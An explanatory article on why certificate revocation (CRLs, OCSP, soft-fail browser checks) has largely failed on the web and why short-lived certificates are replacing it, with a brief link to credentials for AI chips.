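# The failure of certificate revocation on the web, the turn to short-lived certificates, and what it means for AI chips

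## Certificates and the two ways to end trust in them

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, valid between two dates. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) checks identities and signs the certificates. The CAs, the certificates, the browsers and the rules that govern them make up the web's public key infrastructure, or web PKI. It issues certificates cheaply and in enormous numbers, but it has never had a reliable way to withdraw one early from every program that relies on it.

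Anyone can check a signed statement without asking the signer, so a copy is as good as the original. Cooper (2008), in *RFC 5280 PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, the internet standard for certificates, treats this as an advantage because certificates can travel over untrusted networks and sit in unsecured storage. The program that uses a certificate can verify the signature and the dates itself. But the signer cannot change copies that are already in circulation, so if the statement becomes false, every copy still passes the same check until the end date.

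### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that the holder shares freely. The holder can use the private key to sign a message by computing a signature, a number that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes, as long as the private key is too hard to guess.

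In October 2026, eight private keys belonging to a CA named eMudhra turned out to be very easy to guess. The person who reported the problem, under the name Wayne, proved it by signing a short message with each key, and *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) includes the signatures so that anyone can check them against eMudhra's public keys. Tsai (2026), in a blog post of the same name, quotes a news report that gives the keys as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. The number of possible private keys of that type is normally 116 digits long.

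A certificate is a signed document that contains a public key and a name. Geoff Huston's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reproduces in full a certificate he obtained for a test site. The certificate contains the site's name, listed as the subject, and the site's public key. It also has a serial number of 36 hexadecimal digits, which distinguishes it from all others by the same issuer, and is valid from 21 April to 20 July 2026. The issuer is Let's Encrypt, the CA with the highest volume on the web. Its signature covers all of these fields, so nobody can swap the key or extend the end date without invalidating the signature.

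A web server sends its certificate to every visitor, so nothing in it is secret. At the start of a connection, the server also proves that it holds the matching private key. An impostor therefore needs the private key as well as a copy of the certificate, and with both it looks exactly like the real site.

### The chain, and who plays which part

To check Let's Encrypt's signature, a browser needs Let's Encrypt's public key and a reason to believe the key is genuine. Browsers and operating systems therefore come with a root store, a list of CAs that their makers have decided to accept. These root CAs rarely sign website certificates themselves. Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and uses them to sign certificates for intermediate CAs, whose keys sign the website certificates. For Huston's test site, an intermediate named E8 signed the site's certificate, and a root named ISRG Root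 X2 signed E8's, according to Let's Encrypt's list of its own CAs. The server sends the site's certificate and the intermediate's together, and the browser checks each signature in turn until it reaches a root in its store.

Certificates higher in this chain last longer. The test site's certificate had 90 days, and E8's runs until March 2027. *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) gives a lifetime of twenty years for one of Let's Encrypt's new roots and for the older ISRG Root X1. Root stores can drop a root before it expires, because the makers of browsers and operating systems set their own limits. Let's Encrypt expects them to drop X1 around June 2030, fifteen years after its creation. No higher authority can withdraw a root, so ending trust in one means editing the root stores.

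The subscriber is the party that receives a certificate, usually the operator of a website. The relying party is the person, program or device that decides whether to accept the certificate; on the web this is in practice the browser. The subscriber has an agreement with the CA, but the relying party has usually never dealt with the CA. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, writes the rules for CAs. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* state that the rules bind a CA only once browser makers and other software suppliers adopt and enforce them.

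### One certificate from first request to expiry

Software can now manage most of a certificate's life without human involvement. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes the steps for a server that runs a program using ACME, a protocol for obtaining and renewing certificates automatically.

1. The program creates a key pair for its account with the CA and asks what it must do to prove control of a domain.
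2. The CA sets a challenge, for instance to place a file at a specified path on the site.
3. The program places the file and the CA fetches it from several points on the network at once. The fetch cannot use an encrypted connection, since the site may not have a certificate yet, and an attacker will find it harder to tamper with several routes than with one.
4. The program sends a request that contains the site's public key, signed with the matching private key and again with the account key. The CA checks both signatures and issues the certificate.
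5. The CA also submits the certificate to Certificate Transparency logs, public records in which anyone can look for certificates that name their domain.

The server then presents the certificate to visitors until it is due for renewal. Renewal repeats the sequence and produces a separate certificate with its own serial number and dates. Without renewal, the old certificate expires. Since March 2026, the Forum's rules have limited website certificates to 200 days of validity. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029.

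Step 3 shows only that the applicant controlled the domain at one moment. A CA may also reuse that proof for later certificates, so even a new certificate can be based on proof that is currently up to 200 days old (10 days from March 2029).

### How a certificate becomes wrong before its end date

The clearest case is a stolen private key. Under the Forum's rules, a key counts as compromised once an unauthorised person has had access to it, even if that person has not used it. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) cites a breach at the hosting company GoDaddy that affected 1.2 million customers and exposed some customers' private keys.

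A domain can also change hands. The seller keeps the private key and an unexpired certificate, and so can still impersonate the buyer's site. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could set this up almost for free by registering a domain, obtaining a certificate with the longest available lifetime (then about 13 months), returning the domain for a refund and waiting for somebody else to buy it.

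Changing hosting company has a similar effect. Many site operators never hold their own private key, because the hosting company or content delivery network that serves their pages obtains the certificate and keeps the key. When the operator moves elsewhere, the former provider still has a working key for a site it no longer serves. Such cases require no mistake or attack, which is partly why they are common. Ma and colleagues counted thousands of newly affected domains a day.

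Finally, the certificate may have been wrong from the start. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian CA, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address where the network company Cloudflare runs a public look-up service for domain names. Fina had not asked Cloudflare, and later told the company that the certificates were internal tests. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the timeline. Fina revoked some certificates within minutes of issuing them, but one from 24 May 2025 remained in force until 4 September. After Cloudflare complained, Fina took about eighteen hours to revoke the rest. Noticing the certificates had taken far longer, even though they were in public logs and Cloudflare itself runs a service that watches those logs.

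A CA can also do its checks and still certify the wrong party. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers*, reports that Google warned of counterfeit certificates for major services after attackers hijacked three country-code top-level domains, the national endings of web addresses. Whoever controls such a domain may be able to answer a CA's challenge for the names under it.

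In all these cases, the wrong party needs not only a key and a certificate but also a way to get between the visitor and the real site, for example by controlling a local network or corrupting the look-up of domain names. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the Fina certificates in this way, and Ma and colleagues had no data on whether anyone was exploiting the certificates they counted. The danger is that the holder of the key could misuse the certificate for as long as browsers accept it.

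### Revocation and expiry

Revocation means declaring a certificate invalid before its expiry date. The CA does this by publishing the certificate's serial number as revoked. It cannot alter the certificate itself, so a relying party that has not seen the published notice cannot tell that the certificate has been revoked.

Revocation therefore requires several parties to act in turn. Somebody has to notice the problem and report it. The CA then has to confirm it and publish the revocation. The CA/Browser Forum allows 24 hours for this if the private key has leaked or the proof of domain control was unsound, and up to five days for most other reasons. Finally, word of the revocation has to reach every relying party, and each has to act on it. The Forum's section on relying parties' duties contains no requirement to do so, only a note that they "should check" the status of certificates. If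 anybody in this sequence does nothing, the certificate stays usable until its end date.

Huston obtained his certificate to test this. He revoked it less than four hours after it became valid and confirmed that its serial number had appeared in Let's Encrypt's published list. Two days after the revocation, he opened the site in Firefox, Chrome and Safari, and all three accepted the certificate. This was a single certificate for an unimportant site, and browser makers move much faster when the stakes are high. Within about three days of Wayne's report, they blocked eMudhra's eight intermediates, any of which would have let an attacker impersonate any website. But Tsai notes that some command-line tools on Apple's computers use a separate file of accepted roots, and check neither Apple's block nor revocation for certificates that lead to a root in that file. Fixing this required an operating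 system update or users editing the file by hand.

A relying party that tries to check a certificate's revocation status may also get no answer. Accepting the certificate anyway is called soft-fail, and an attacker who can block the check can exploit it. Rejecting the certificate is called hard-fail, and it means a fault at the CA can make working websites unreachable.

Expiry is the end of a certificate's validity on the date written inside it. Nobody has to be notified, because every copy carries the date and the relying party needs only a clock. Trust ends by default unless the subscriber requests a new certificate and the CA agrees to issue one. A former domain owner or hosting company that tries to renew will fail the challenge once the old proof is too old to reuse. A stolen key loses its value when the certificate expires, unless the operator has not noticed the theft and renews with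 the same key pair. The thief can then use the new certificate too.

Expiry has drawbacks too. It gives no protection until the date arrives, so a key stolen on the first day of a 200-day certificate is useful for the other 199. It also affects honest holders as well as impostors, and browsers stop trusting a site if its operator forgets to renew. Ma and colleagues describe revocation as the first line of defence and expiry as the final backstop. As revocation has proved weaker, the web has come to rely more on expiry.

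The same choice arises for AI chips, the processors built to train and run AI models. A chip may present a signed credential to prove what it is, or accept one as permission to work. In either case, someone must be able to end the credential. Whether it should expire on its own or stay valid until someone revokes it depends on who checks it and whether that party wants the check to work.

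## How revocation lists and online status checks work

A CA has two standard ways to tell browsers which certificates it has revoked. It can publish a signed list of all of them or answer queries about one certificate at a time. With either method, browsers don't learn of a revocation immediately, even when every party does its job.

### Certificate revocation lists

The older method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). It has one entry for each revoked certificate, with the serial number, the revocation date and sometimes a code for the reason, such as a compromised key. *Revocation* (Huston, 2026) reproduces a list of 1,562 entries from E8, the Let's Encrypt intermediate that signed Huston's test certificate. The list also gives its issue date (22 April 2026), the date by which the next list is due (1 May) and a number that increases with each new list.

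E8 signs the list with its own private key. Cooper also allows a CA to use a separate key for its lists or to have another organisation issue them, but browsers must then check a second chain of certificates. Like a certificate, the signed list is safe to send over an unencrypted connection.

Each certificate contains the address of the list that covers it, in a field called the CRL distribution point. A browser can check a website's certificate in four steps.

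1. Download the list from the address in the certificate.
2. Check the signature on the list, following the chain up to a root in the root store.
3. Check that the next list is not yet due.
4. Search the list for the certificate's serial number.

If the number is absent, the CA had not revoked the certificate when it issued the list. The browser may keep its copy until the next list is due, which saves downloads, but the copy won't include newer revocations. If E8 revoked a certificate on the afternoon of 22 April, a browser that had downloaded E8's list that morning could go on accepting the certificate until 1 May.

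Because of the due date, each list goes stale after some days, and the CA has to sign a replacement even if the entries haven't changed. Without a due date, an attacker could give the browser a list from before the revocation, and the browser would have no reason to reject it because the old list's signature would still be valid.

CAs disagree about how often to reissue their revocation lists. In *SC-63*, a 2023 proposal from Google's Chrome Root Program to the CA/Browser Forum, Dickson and Clements suggested that a CA issue a new list within 24 hours of any revocation. If nothing had been revoked, the CA would reissue its list every seven days, or every four if some of its certificates did not support online status checks. One participant in the discussion had argued that reissuing an unchanged list more often adds no security. Another preferred a fixed daily schedule because it is easier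 to automate and less likely to go wrong.

### Why the lists grow

A revoked certificate stays on the list until it expires and appears on at least one list issued after that, so even a certificate revoked seconds before it expires is listed at least once. The length of the list therefore depends on how many certificates the CA revokes and how much time those certificates had left. If a CA revokes 1,000 certificates a day, its list will settle at about 60,000 entries if they have an average of 60 days left, or about 300,000 if they have 300.

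To check one certificate against a revocation list, a browser has to download every entry on the list. Netcraft's *Revoke the time is nigh*, written in 2014, gives an extreme example, an 11 MB list from the US Treasury with more than 200,000 entries that served a single publicly accessible certificate. The lists of all publicly trusted CAs together came to more than 100 MB, and some took over a minute to download on a fast desktop connection. By August 2025 there were about 3,000 lists totaling 300 MB, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Downloading them once would not be enough, because CAs add tens of thousands of entries a day and remove a similar number as certificates expire, as Schanck notes in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*.

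A CA can partly remedy this in two ways. It can publish a delta CRL, which contains only the changes since an earlier full list, but Cooper's standard does not require browsers to support delta CRLs. It can also split its list into parts and put the address of the relevant part in each certificate, as Let's Encrypt does. This makes each download smaller, but a browser still receives hundreds or thousands of entries it does not need.

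### Heartbleed

In April 2014, the public learned of a bug called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, the encryption library that most web servers used. According to Cloudflare's *Heartbleed revisited*, attackers could abuse a feature called heartbeats to read a server's memory, including its private key. Mutton (2014) points out in *Certificate revocation* that most servers' logs would have shown no sign of such an attack. Operators could not tell whether their keys had leaked, so the safe course was to assume that they had.

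A thief could still use the old certificate after the operator installed a new one. Some certificates at the time were valid for up to five years, so the operator also had to have the old one revoked. CAs revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the week after the announcement.

Cloudflare then replaced and revoked all the certificates it managed for its customers' websites. Most came from a CA called GlobalSign, and one of GlobalSign's revocation lists gained almost 134,000 entries, according to Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* (2014). Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that the list grew from about 22 KB to about 4.7 MB, which is roughly 35 bytes for each new entry.

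Browsers and operating systems that used the list, mostly on Windows, now had to download 4.7 MB to check one certificate. This added about 40 gigabits per second of traffic, or about 1,000 full downloads every second. Cloudflare estimated that this traffic would cost 400,000 dollars a month, assuming a price of 10 dollars a month for each megabit per second. The same number of downloads at the old size would have cost less than 2,000 dollars a month.

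Schanck treats the 400,000 dollars as an actual increase in the CA's bill, but Cloudflare wrote only that the traffic "would have added" this amount. Cloudflare was already helping to distribute GlobalSign's lists, and it carried most of the load without charging extra. The price is also uncertain, because Cloudflare calculated more than 950,000 dollars using Amazon's published rates, before any discount.

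Either figure means that a CA pays more to distribute its lists just when it most needs to revoke certificates. Cloudflare suggested that this explained the slow pace of revocation elsewhere, though it also advertised its services to CAs in the same post. Netcraft calculated that if CAs revoked every certificate that Heartbleed had put at risk, the lists would grow by about 35 per cent.

### Asking about one certificate

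The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which dates from 1999, avoids the long download. The browser sends the CA a query about one certificate and receives a short signed answer. *RFC 6960* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines both messages.

The certificate contains the address for queries, as well as the address of the CRL. The query contains the certificate's serial number and hashes (short fingerprints) of the issuing CA's name and public key. It includes the key's hash because two CAs might have the same name. The answer repeats these details and gives the certificate's status, the time when that status was correct, and usually a time by which newer information will be available. The CA signs the answer itself or authorises another server to do so by issuing it a specially marked certificate.

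There are three possible statuses:

- "Good" means that the CA has not revoked any current certificate with this serial number. It does not guarantee that the CA ever issued one, so a forged certificate with an invented serial number could get the same answer. The 2013 version of the protocol allows CAs to answer "revoked" in such cases, but does not require it.
- "Revoked" means that the browser should reject the certificate. The answer includes the date of revocation and may include the reason.
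- "Unknown" means that the server has no information about the certificate, usually because it does not answer for the CA that issued it. The browser may then try another source, such as a CRL.

The server can also return an error, such as "try again later." Error messages have no signature, so anyone on the network between the browser and the CA can forge them.

The browser checks that the answer is about the right certificate, was signed by an authorised server and is still current. In Huston's example from March 2022, Let's Encrypt had revoked a certificate on 8 March. The answer gives the certificate's status as of 13 March and is valid until 20 March.

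Because an answer is valid for a week, a browser can store it and reuse it on later visits. The CA can also sign one answer in advance and send copies to everybody who asks, which takes much less computation than signing a new one for each query. Schanck found that in a test version of Firefox without its newer revocation system, 55 per cent of checks used an answer the browser had stored, 28 per cent used one the website had sent with its certificate, and only 17 per cent required a new query.

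Even a new query may not return new information. Huston describes the typical answer as an extract from the CA's current CRL, so the CA is in effect searching the list for the browser.

### The replay window

An answer that the CA signed before revoking a certificate remains valid until it expires. Suppose a CA signs a "good" answer at noon on 1 June, valid until noon on 8 June. A thief who has copied the website's private key requests this answer, as anybody can, and saves it. At one o'clock the CA learns of the theft and revokes the certificate, but the thief can keep using the saved answer until noon on 8 June.

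From then on, the CA answers "revoked". But if the thief controls the visitor's network, they can intercept the browser's query and return the saved answer. That answer has a genuine signature, concerns the right certificate and has not expired, so the browser can carry out every check correctly and still accept the stolen certificate for another six days and 23 hours.

More generally, suppose answers are valid for V days and the CA signs a new one every u days. At the moment of revocation, the latest "good" answer is at most u days old, so the thief can use it for between V − u and V days. If answers are valid for seven days and the CA signs a new one every three days, the thief has between four and seven days. Signing more often helps browsers that request a new answer, but only a shorter validity period shortens the life of the thief's copy. The Forum's rules allow validity periods from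 eight hours to ten days.

The delay can occur even if no attacker replays an old answer. If a visitor opened the site at noon on 1 June, their browser may have stored the "good" answer, and it need not check again for a week. CRLs have the same weakness, since an old list remains usable until the next one is due.

The protocol offers an optional defence against replayed answers called a nonce, a random number that the browser puts in its query and the CA copies into the signed answer. A saved answer would have the wrong number. But the CA then has to sign a new answer for every query instead of preparing answers in advance. Let's Encrypt alone was receiving well over 100,000 queries a second at the start of 2025. Santesson and colleagues leave each operator to weigh the benefit of prepared answers against the risk of replay.

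With OCSP, a revoked certificate can remain usable until the last "good" answer expires, rather than until the certificate itself expires. This is a large improvement if the certificate has a year left, but a seven-day answer may offer no improvement if the certificate has less than a week left.

### The delay

A browser that follows the protocol waits for an answer before accepting the certificate, so a new query delays the page. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL*, a February 2012 post on Chrome engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, gave a median of about 300 milliseconds for a successful check and a mean of nearly a second. The gap implies that a minority of checks took far longer than the rest.

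In August 2025, Mozilla reported that OCSP queries delayed Firefox's connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. This measurement and the earlier one come from different browsers, so they do not show exactly how much OCSP had improved, but the delay was still noticeable.

Most connections avoid this wait by using a stored answer. Schanck reports an experiment in which Firefox replaced most OCSP checks with CRLite, a compressed list of revocations kept on the user's device. The average time to set up a secure connection fell from 172.4 to 143.4 milliseconds. Both averages include the many connections that would not have needed a new query anyway. If about one connection in six had needed one, as in Firefox's test version, each avoided query would have saved about 200 milliseconds on average.

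A thorough browser would also check the intermediate certificates in the chain, which can require more queries. OCSP also requires the CA's servers to be available and fast whenever somebody opens a website. Without OCSP, the CA plays no part in a visit to a site that already has its certificate.

### What a query reveals

The CA can match the serial number in a status query to a certificate, and therefore to a site. The query also comes from the visitor's internet address at about the time of the visit, so the CA learns who is visiting which site and when, but not which pages they open. If a certificate covers several sites, the CA learns only that the visitor is going to one of them.

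Browsers usually send these queries over unencrypted connections, so the operator of a Wi-Fi network or an internet provider can read them too. They can then look up the serial number in the public Certificate Transparency logs to find the site's name. The protocol permits encryption, but the CA's server would then need its own certificate, and the browser would have to check whether that certificate was still valid.

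An OCSP query often reveals little new to an observer on the network, because other parts of the connection may also reveal the site's name. The query matters more as browsers encrypt those parts, and Mozilla presented its decision to drop most OCSP queries as a complement to that work. The query also reveals the visit to the CA, which would otherwise have no way of knowing about it.

Storing answers reduces the leak, since the browser does not send another query until the stored answer expires. But the CA may still build a record of people's browsing. Dickson and Clements warn that a breach of the CA's logs could make the record public, or a subpoena could bring it before a court. Huston expects CAs to exploit the information commercially, but gives no example of one that has.

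Downloading a CRL reveals much less, because the CA learns only that somebody wants to check one of the many certificates the list covers. This protection weakens as CAs split their lists into smaller parts. During the discussion of Dickson and Clements's proposal, one participant objected that it wouldn't stop a CA from making the parts so small that each identified a single site.

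## Why browsers accept a certificate when the check fails

A revocation check protects the visitor only if the browser gets an answer. In March 2011, Langley tested what browsers did without one for ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work*. He wrote a small program that relayed a browser's traffic to secure websites but returned an error to every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari showed no sign of a problem. Firefox also opened the site, and only removed the special marking it gave to Extended Validation (EV) certificates, for which CAs check the holder's identity more strictly. Chrome showed a small warning that Langley suspected many people would ignore. All of these browsers soft-failed, so they would have accepted a revoked certificate too.

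### What hard-fail would break

Most missing answers have innocent causes, such as a dropped connection or a fault in a CA's server. Hotel and airport networks often block all other traffic until a guest signs in or pays on a login page. If that page has a certificate, the browser needs to ask the CA about it, but the network blocks that request too. With hard-fail, the browser would reject the login page and the guest could never get online. Mutton notes that the hotel could let status queries through or the login page could supply the CA's answer, but a browser maker controls neither. Sullivan adds in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*, a Cloudflare article, that people who often see false warnings learn to click through them.

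Even rare failures add up, because a page may load images, scripts and adverts from many other sites, each with its own certificate. If a page needs 20 checks and each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, all 20 succeed on about 98 per cent of visits (0.999²⁰). Under hard-fail, the browser would block the page or load it incompletely on about one visit in 50.

This calculation assumes that the browser has no stored answers and that failures are independent. If the browser has stored answers for most checks and only 17 per cent require a new query, as in the test version of Firefox that Schanck measured, the page needs 3.4 queries on average and about one load in 300 fails. But failures at a CA tend to cluster. A status server that is down for 0.1 per cent of the year is down for nearly nine hours, and if those hours are consecutive, visitors without a stored answer cannot open any site that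 uses that CA during that time.

Langley imagined a six-hour outage of this kind at Verisign, then a major CA, and feared that it would make sites reconsider using encryption at all. An attacker could also cause an outage by flooding the status server with traffic, taking down many sites at once. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), he argued that hard-fail would draw such attacks to the CAs, and doubted that they could afford the defences.

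Until 2011, Chrome did use hard-fail for sites with HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to connect only over encrypted connections. In *Revocation check failures for HSTS sites*, Langley (2011) announced that Chrome 12 would stop doing this. Several Google services had adopted HSTS or were about to, and he called it unacceptable that a failure of the CA's servers could bring them down. Google, which made the browser and also ran some of the sites that hard-fail would have protected, preferred to keep those sites available.

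### Where the attacker stands

Soft-fail avoids the disruption, but Langley argued that it gives visitors almost no protection. In 2012, on ImperialViolet, he compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A thief with a stolen key and a revoked certificate must also intercept the traffic between the visitor and the site. Langley went through the places where the thief could do this.

Most such attackers are near the visitor. They may run a fake Wi-Fi access point or work at the visitor's internet provider. All of the visitor's traffic passes through them, so they can discard the browser's query to the CA. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the certificate.

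A state can do the same from further away, because it controls the cables that enter and leave the country. Langley's example was Syria intercepting connections to Facebook. Browsers in Syria would send their status queries over the same cables, so the state could block the queries too.

Ralph Holz objected on a mailing list that OCSP would still work against an attacker who did not control the visitor's own gateway. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, replied that such an attacker is hard to imagine. Beyond the visitor's provider, traffic to the site and traffic to the CA may take different routes, but a network operator big enough to carry one can announce false routes to attract the other as well.

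An attacker near the website's servers, by contrast, sees all the traffic to the site but not the queries to the CA, which go elsewhere. In 2011 Langley granted that revocation works against this attacker, because visitors receive a definite "revoked" answer from the CA. He later gave two reasons why it still fails. The attacker can send a saved "good" answer along with the certificate, so the browser doesn't need to query the CA. They can also get new certificates by answering a CA's challenge in the site's place.

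Both methods also work for a domain hijacker, who persuades a registrar (a company that registers domain names) to point the site's name at the hijacker's server. Langley expected the owner to notice and correct most hijackings before the saved answer expired. If the hijacking lasted longer, the hijacker could get certificates from one CA after another. Each time the owner had one revoked, the hijacker would have another and could still use the old one for several days.

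Hard-fail would not help in these last two cases, because the browser would still accept a saved "good" answer or a newly issued certificate. It would help against the attacker near the visitor and against the state, because a browser that insisted on an answer would stop both once their last saved answer had expired. Langley therefore makes a good case that soft-fail is nearly useless, but his case against hard-fail depends on the sites it would make unreachable.

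His argument about new certificates is also somewhat weaker now that CAs check domains from several points on the network and submit new certificates to public logs. Neither measure stops a hijacker who controls the domain's DNS records, because every check then reaches the hijacker's server.

Microsoft's *The Value of Certificate Revocation Lists (CRLs) in a PKI* replies to Langley that a well-run CA issues certificates only to users and devices that its manager has approved. This is a fair answer for a company with its own CA, where an attacker cannot go to another issuer. On the web, however, any of the many accepted CAs can issue a certificate for almost any site. According to text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022), a company can set Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser to hard-fail for certificates from its own CA, but for public CAs the strictest setting is soft-fail.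 A company that chooses hard-fail also runs the CA, and it is the company's own staff who lose access if the CA goes down.

Gibson Research Corporation (GRC), a persistent critic of Chrome's policy, defended soft-fail on other grounds, arguing that a user might download a revocation list on a safe network and still have it when an attacker later blocked the check. Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers preferred OCSP to lists. The real site switches to a new certificate after a theft, so a browser visiting it would not check the stolen one. The Windows certificate library did download a list once it had stored 50 OCSP answers from the same CA, but CAs had split their lists to save bandwidth, so the stolen certificate was probably on a different part. Langley thought GRC had in effect argued for sending revocation lists to browsers in advance.

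### Signed software

Langley made an exception for signed software. Developers sign their programs so that a computer can check who made them, and a thief who steals a developer's key can sign malicious programs in that developer's name. The thief can email such a program to a victim without controlling the victim's network, so when the victim's computer checks the certificate, the query will normally reach the CA and return "revoked".

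To block the revocation check, the thief would also have to intercept the victim's traffic, which is much harder than sending an email. Soft-fail is useful here because someone who can deliver a bad certificate can't necessarily block the check. *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation* (Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, 2016) lists software signing on Windows among the important uses of OCSP outside the web.

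### What browsers did in 2015

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) is the most thorough test of the whole revocation system. It describes a deadlock in which website operators saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers saw little point in checking because operators rarely requested revocations. The study tested how far operators, browser makers and CAs were each doing their job.

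To examine what operators did, the study used 74 scans of all internet addresses of the older IPv4 type, made between October 2013 and March 2015. The scans found 38.5 million different certificates, of which 5.07 million led to an accepted root. Over 8 per cent of the unexpired ones had been revoked, most of them because of Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1 per cent. Even so, earlier research cited in the study found that a month after the bug became public, only about 13 per cent of the operators who should have revoked their certificates had done so. Some operators went on using certificates they had revoked. These made up slightly under 1 per cent of the certificates still in use, and one was on an Apple server.

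Checking a certificate against its CA's revocation list often required a browser to download far more data than an OCSP query did. Half of the 2,800 lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but these covered few certificates. The median certificate pointed to a list of 51 KB, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB and had more than 2.6 million entries. An OCSP query and its answer usually came to less than 1 KB. Stapling, in which the website sends the CA's signed answer along with its certificate, would have saved the browser even that query, but only 3 per cent of certificates came exclusively from servers that supported it. The true share is probably higher, because some servers that support stapling have no answer ready for the first visitor.

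Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They created their own root CA, installed it on each test machine, and set up 244 configurations, each with its own certificates and web server so that stored answers could not affect the results. The tests varied the length of the chain, the method of checking, and whether the certificate was EV. They also made the revocation answer unavailable in several ways, such as giving an address that did not exist or using a server that never replied. The table gives the results for an ordinary, non-EV website certificate in a chain with at least one intermediate.

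| Browser in 2015 | Did it check the website's certificate? | What if no answer came? |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 on desktop | No | Accepted |
| Firefox 40 | Only by OCSP | Accepted |
| Safari 6 to 8 | Yes | Accepted |
| Opera 31 | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Yes | Asked the user |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Rejected |
| All mobile browsers tested | No | Accepted |

No browser passed every test, and no phone browser checked any certificate by any method. Android's browsers requested stapled answers but ignored them, even when the answer was "revoked". Liu and colleagues thought this was a deliberate decision to save users' bandwidth, though a stapled answer requires no extra connection.

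In the tests, Safari and Opera, as well as Internet Explorer 11, rejected some chains when they could not download the revocation list for an intermediate certificate, so Langley's 2014 statement that everyone soft-fails was a little too strong. Chrome's substitute for live checks, a selected list of revocations called a CRLSet, contained only 0.35 per cent of the 11.5 million revocations the researchers found on CAs' lists.

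### What has changed since

Live checks have become rarer still. Internet Explorer, the strictest browser in the study, is defunct. The Edge team decided in 2018 to follow Chrome and stop making live checks for most certificates, and Chrome announced that it would also stop checking EV certificates, the only ones it still checked, from version 106. According to Chromium's *CRLSets*, which describes the Chrome project's policy, the browser generally makes no live checks unless a company's administrator turns them on. Firefox still queried CAs about certificates with lifetimes of more than ten days in 2022, but has since dropped most of these queries.

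*Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still says that most browsers soft-fail. This is out of date for Chrome and Edge, which send no OCSP queries and so have no failed queries to ignore. Huston, writing for APNIC in 2026, says that Safari does use OCSP. But the revoked certificate that Safari accepted in his trial contained no OCSP address, so Safari had nowhere to send a query.

Browser makers have moved towards lists of revoked certificates that they compile themselves and deliver in advance. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) reports that Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple all maintain one. A browser with such a list does not need to contact the CA during a visit, so hotel login pages no longer block the check.

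### The case for hard-fail

By contrast, Liu and colleagues concluded from soft-fail's weakness that browsers should reject a certificate when they cannot learn its status. They thought this would alert users to a possible risk and give CAs a reason to run reliable services, because customers would complain if an outage took their sites down. They answered the objection that status servers would become single points of failure by saying that browsers can store the servers' answers and that content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of files on servers around the world, can distribute them.

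Stored answers help, as the example of the 20 checks shows. Microsoft points out that a CA's outage need not affect its revocation lists until the next one is due. But Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 95 per cent of lists expire within 24 hours. OCSP answers usually last for days, but a browser has none stored for a site it is visiting for the first time.

Making answers valid for longer would help websites survive CA outages, but it would help thieves equally. In the earlier example of seven-day answers signed every three days, a thief had at least four days to use a stolen certificate after its revocation. A website that always collects the latest answer can survive a CA outage for the same minimum time, and any change to the schedule that lengthens one of these periods also lengthens the other.

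Zhu and colleagues found that CDNs already served 94 per cent of OCSP queries in 2016, so they were less of a new remedy than the reply implies. CDNs make it much harder to block a CA's answers by flooding a server, but they also concentrate the risk. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) reports that a single company, Akamai, serves 62 per cent of revocation responses. If browsers hard-failed, a fault at Akamai could affect the customers of many CAs at once. A CDN also cannot help if the CA stops signing new answers, or if a hotel's network blocks the query.

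The claim about pressure on CAs has better evidence. When Cloudflare built a system to fetch OCSP answers for every certificate it managed, it found faults at several CAs. One CA's answers were valid for only an hour, and it issued each new answer just as the old one expired, so nobody could be sure of always having a current one. At another, about one request in six failed because some servers had broken down without the CA noticing. That CA also lost a large amount of data twice in the first five months of 2017, after which many requests got only a "try later" response. Sullivan reports that some CAs had outages of several days that did not affect the websites using their certificates.

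Sullivan blames the lack of feedback, and thanks the CAs for fixing the faults that Cloudflare pointed out. This suggests that Liu and colleagues were right about the cause. CAs could run better services, but under soft-fail they had little reason to, and often did not know that anything was wrong. Mozilla's developers faced a smaller version of this problem when they considered ignoring faulty stapled answers. The sites would keep working, but their operators would probably never learn of the fault.

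It is less clear that a browser could have applied the pressure alone. Cloudflare could identify the faulty CA and contact it, but an ordinary visitor sees only that a page will not open, and may conclude that the browser is broken, especially if another browser opens the page. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Browser makers would probably have had to switch together and accept a period of broken pages while CAs improved. Internet Explorer 11 does not settle whether one browser could have gone first, because it may have been less strict in practice than in the tests; text/plain, whose author worked on Internet Explorer at Microsoft, describes soft-fail as the browser's usual behaviour.

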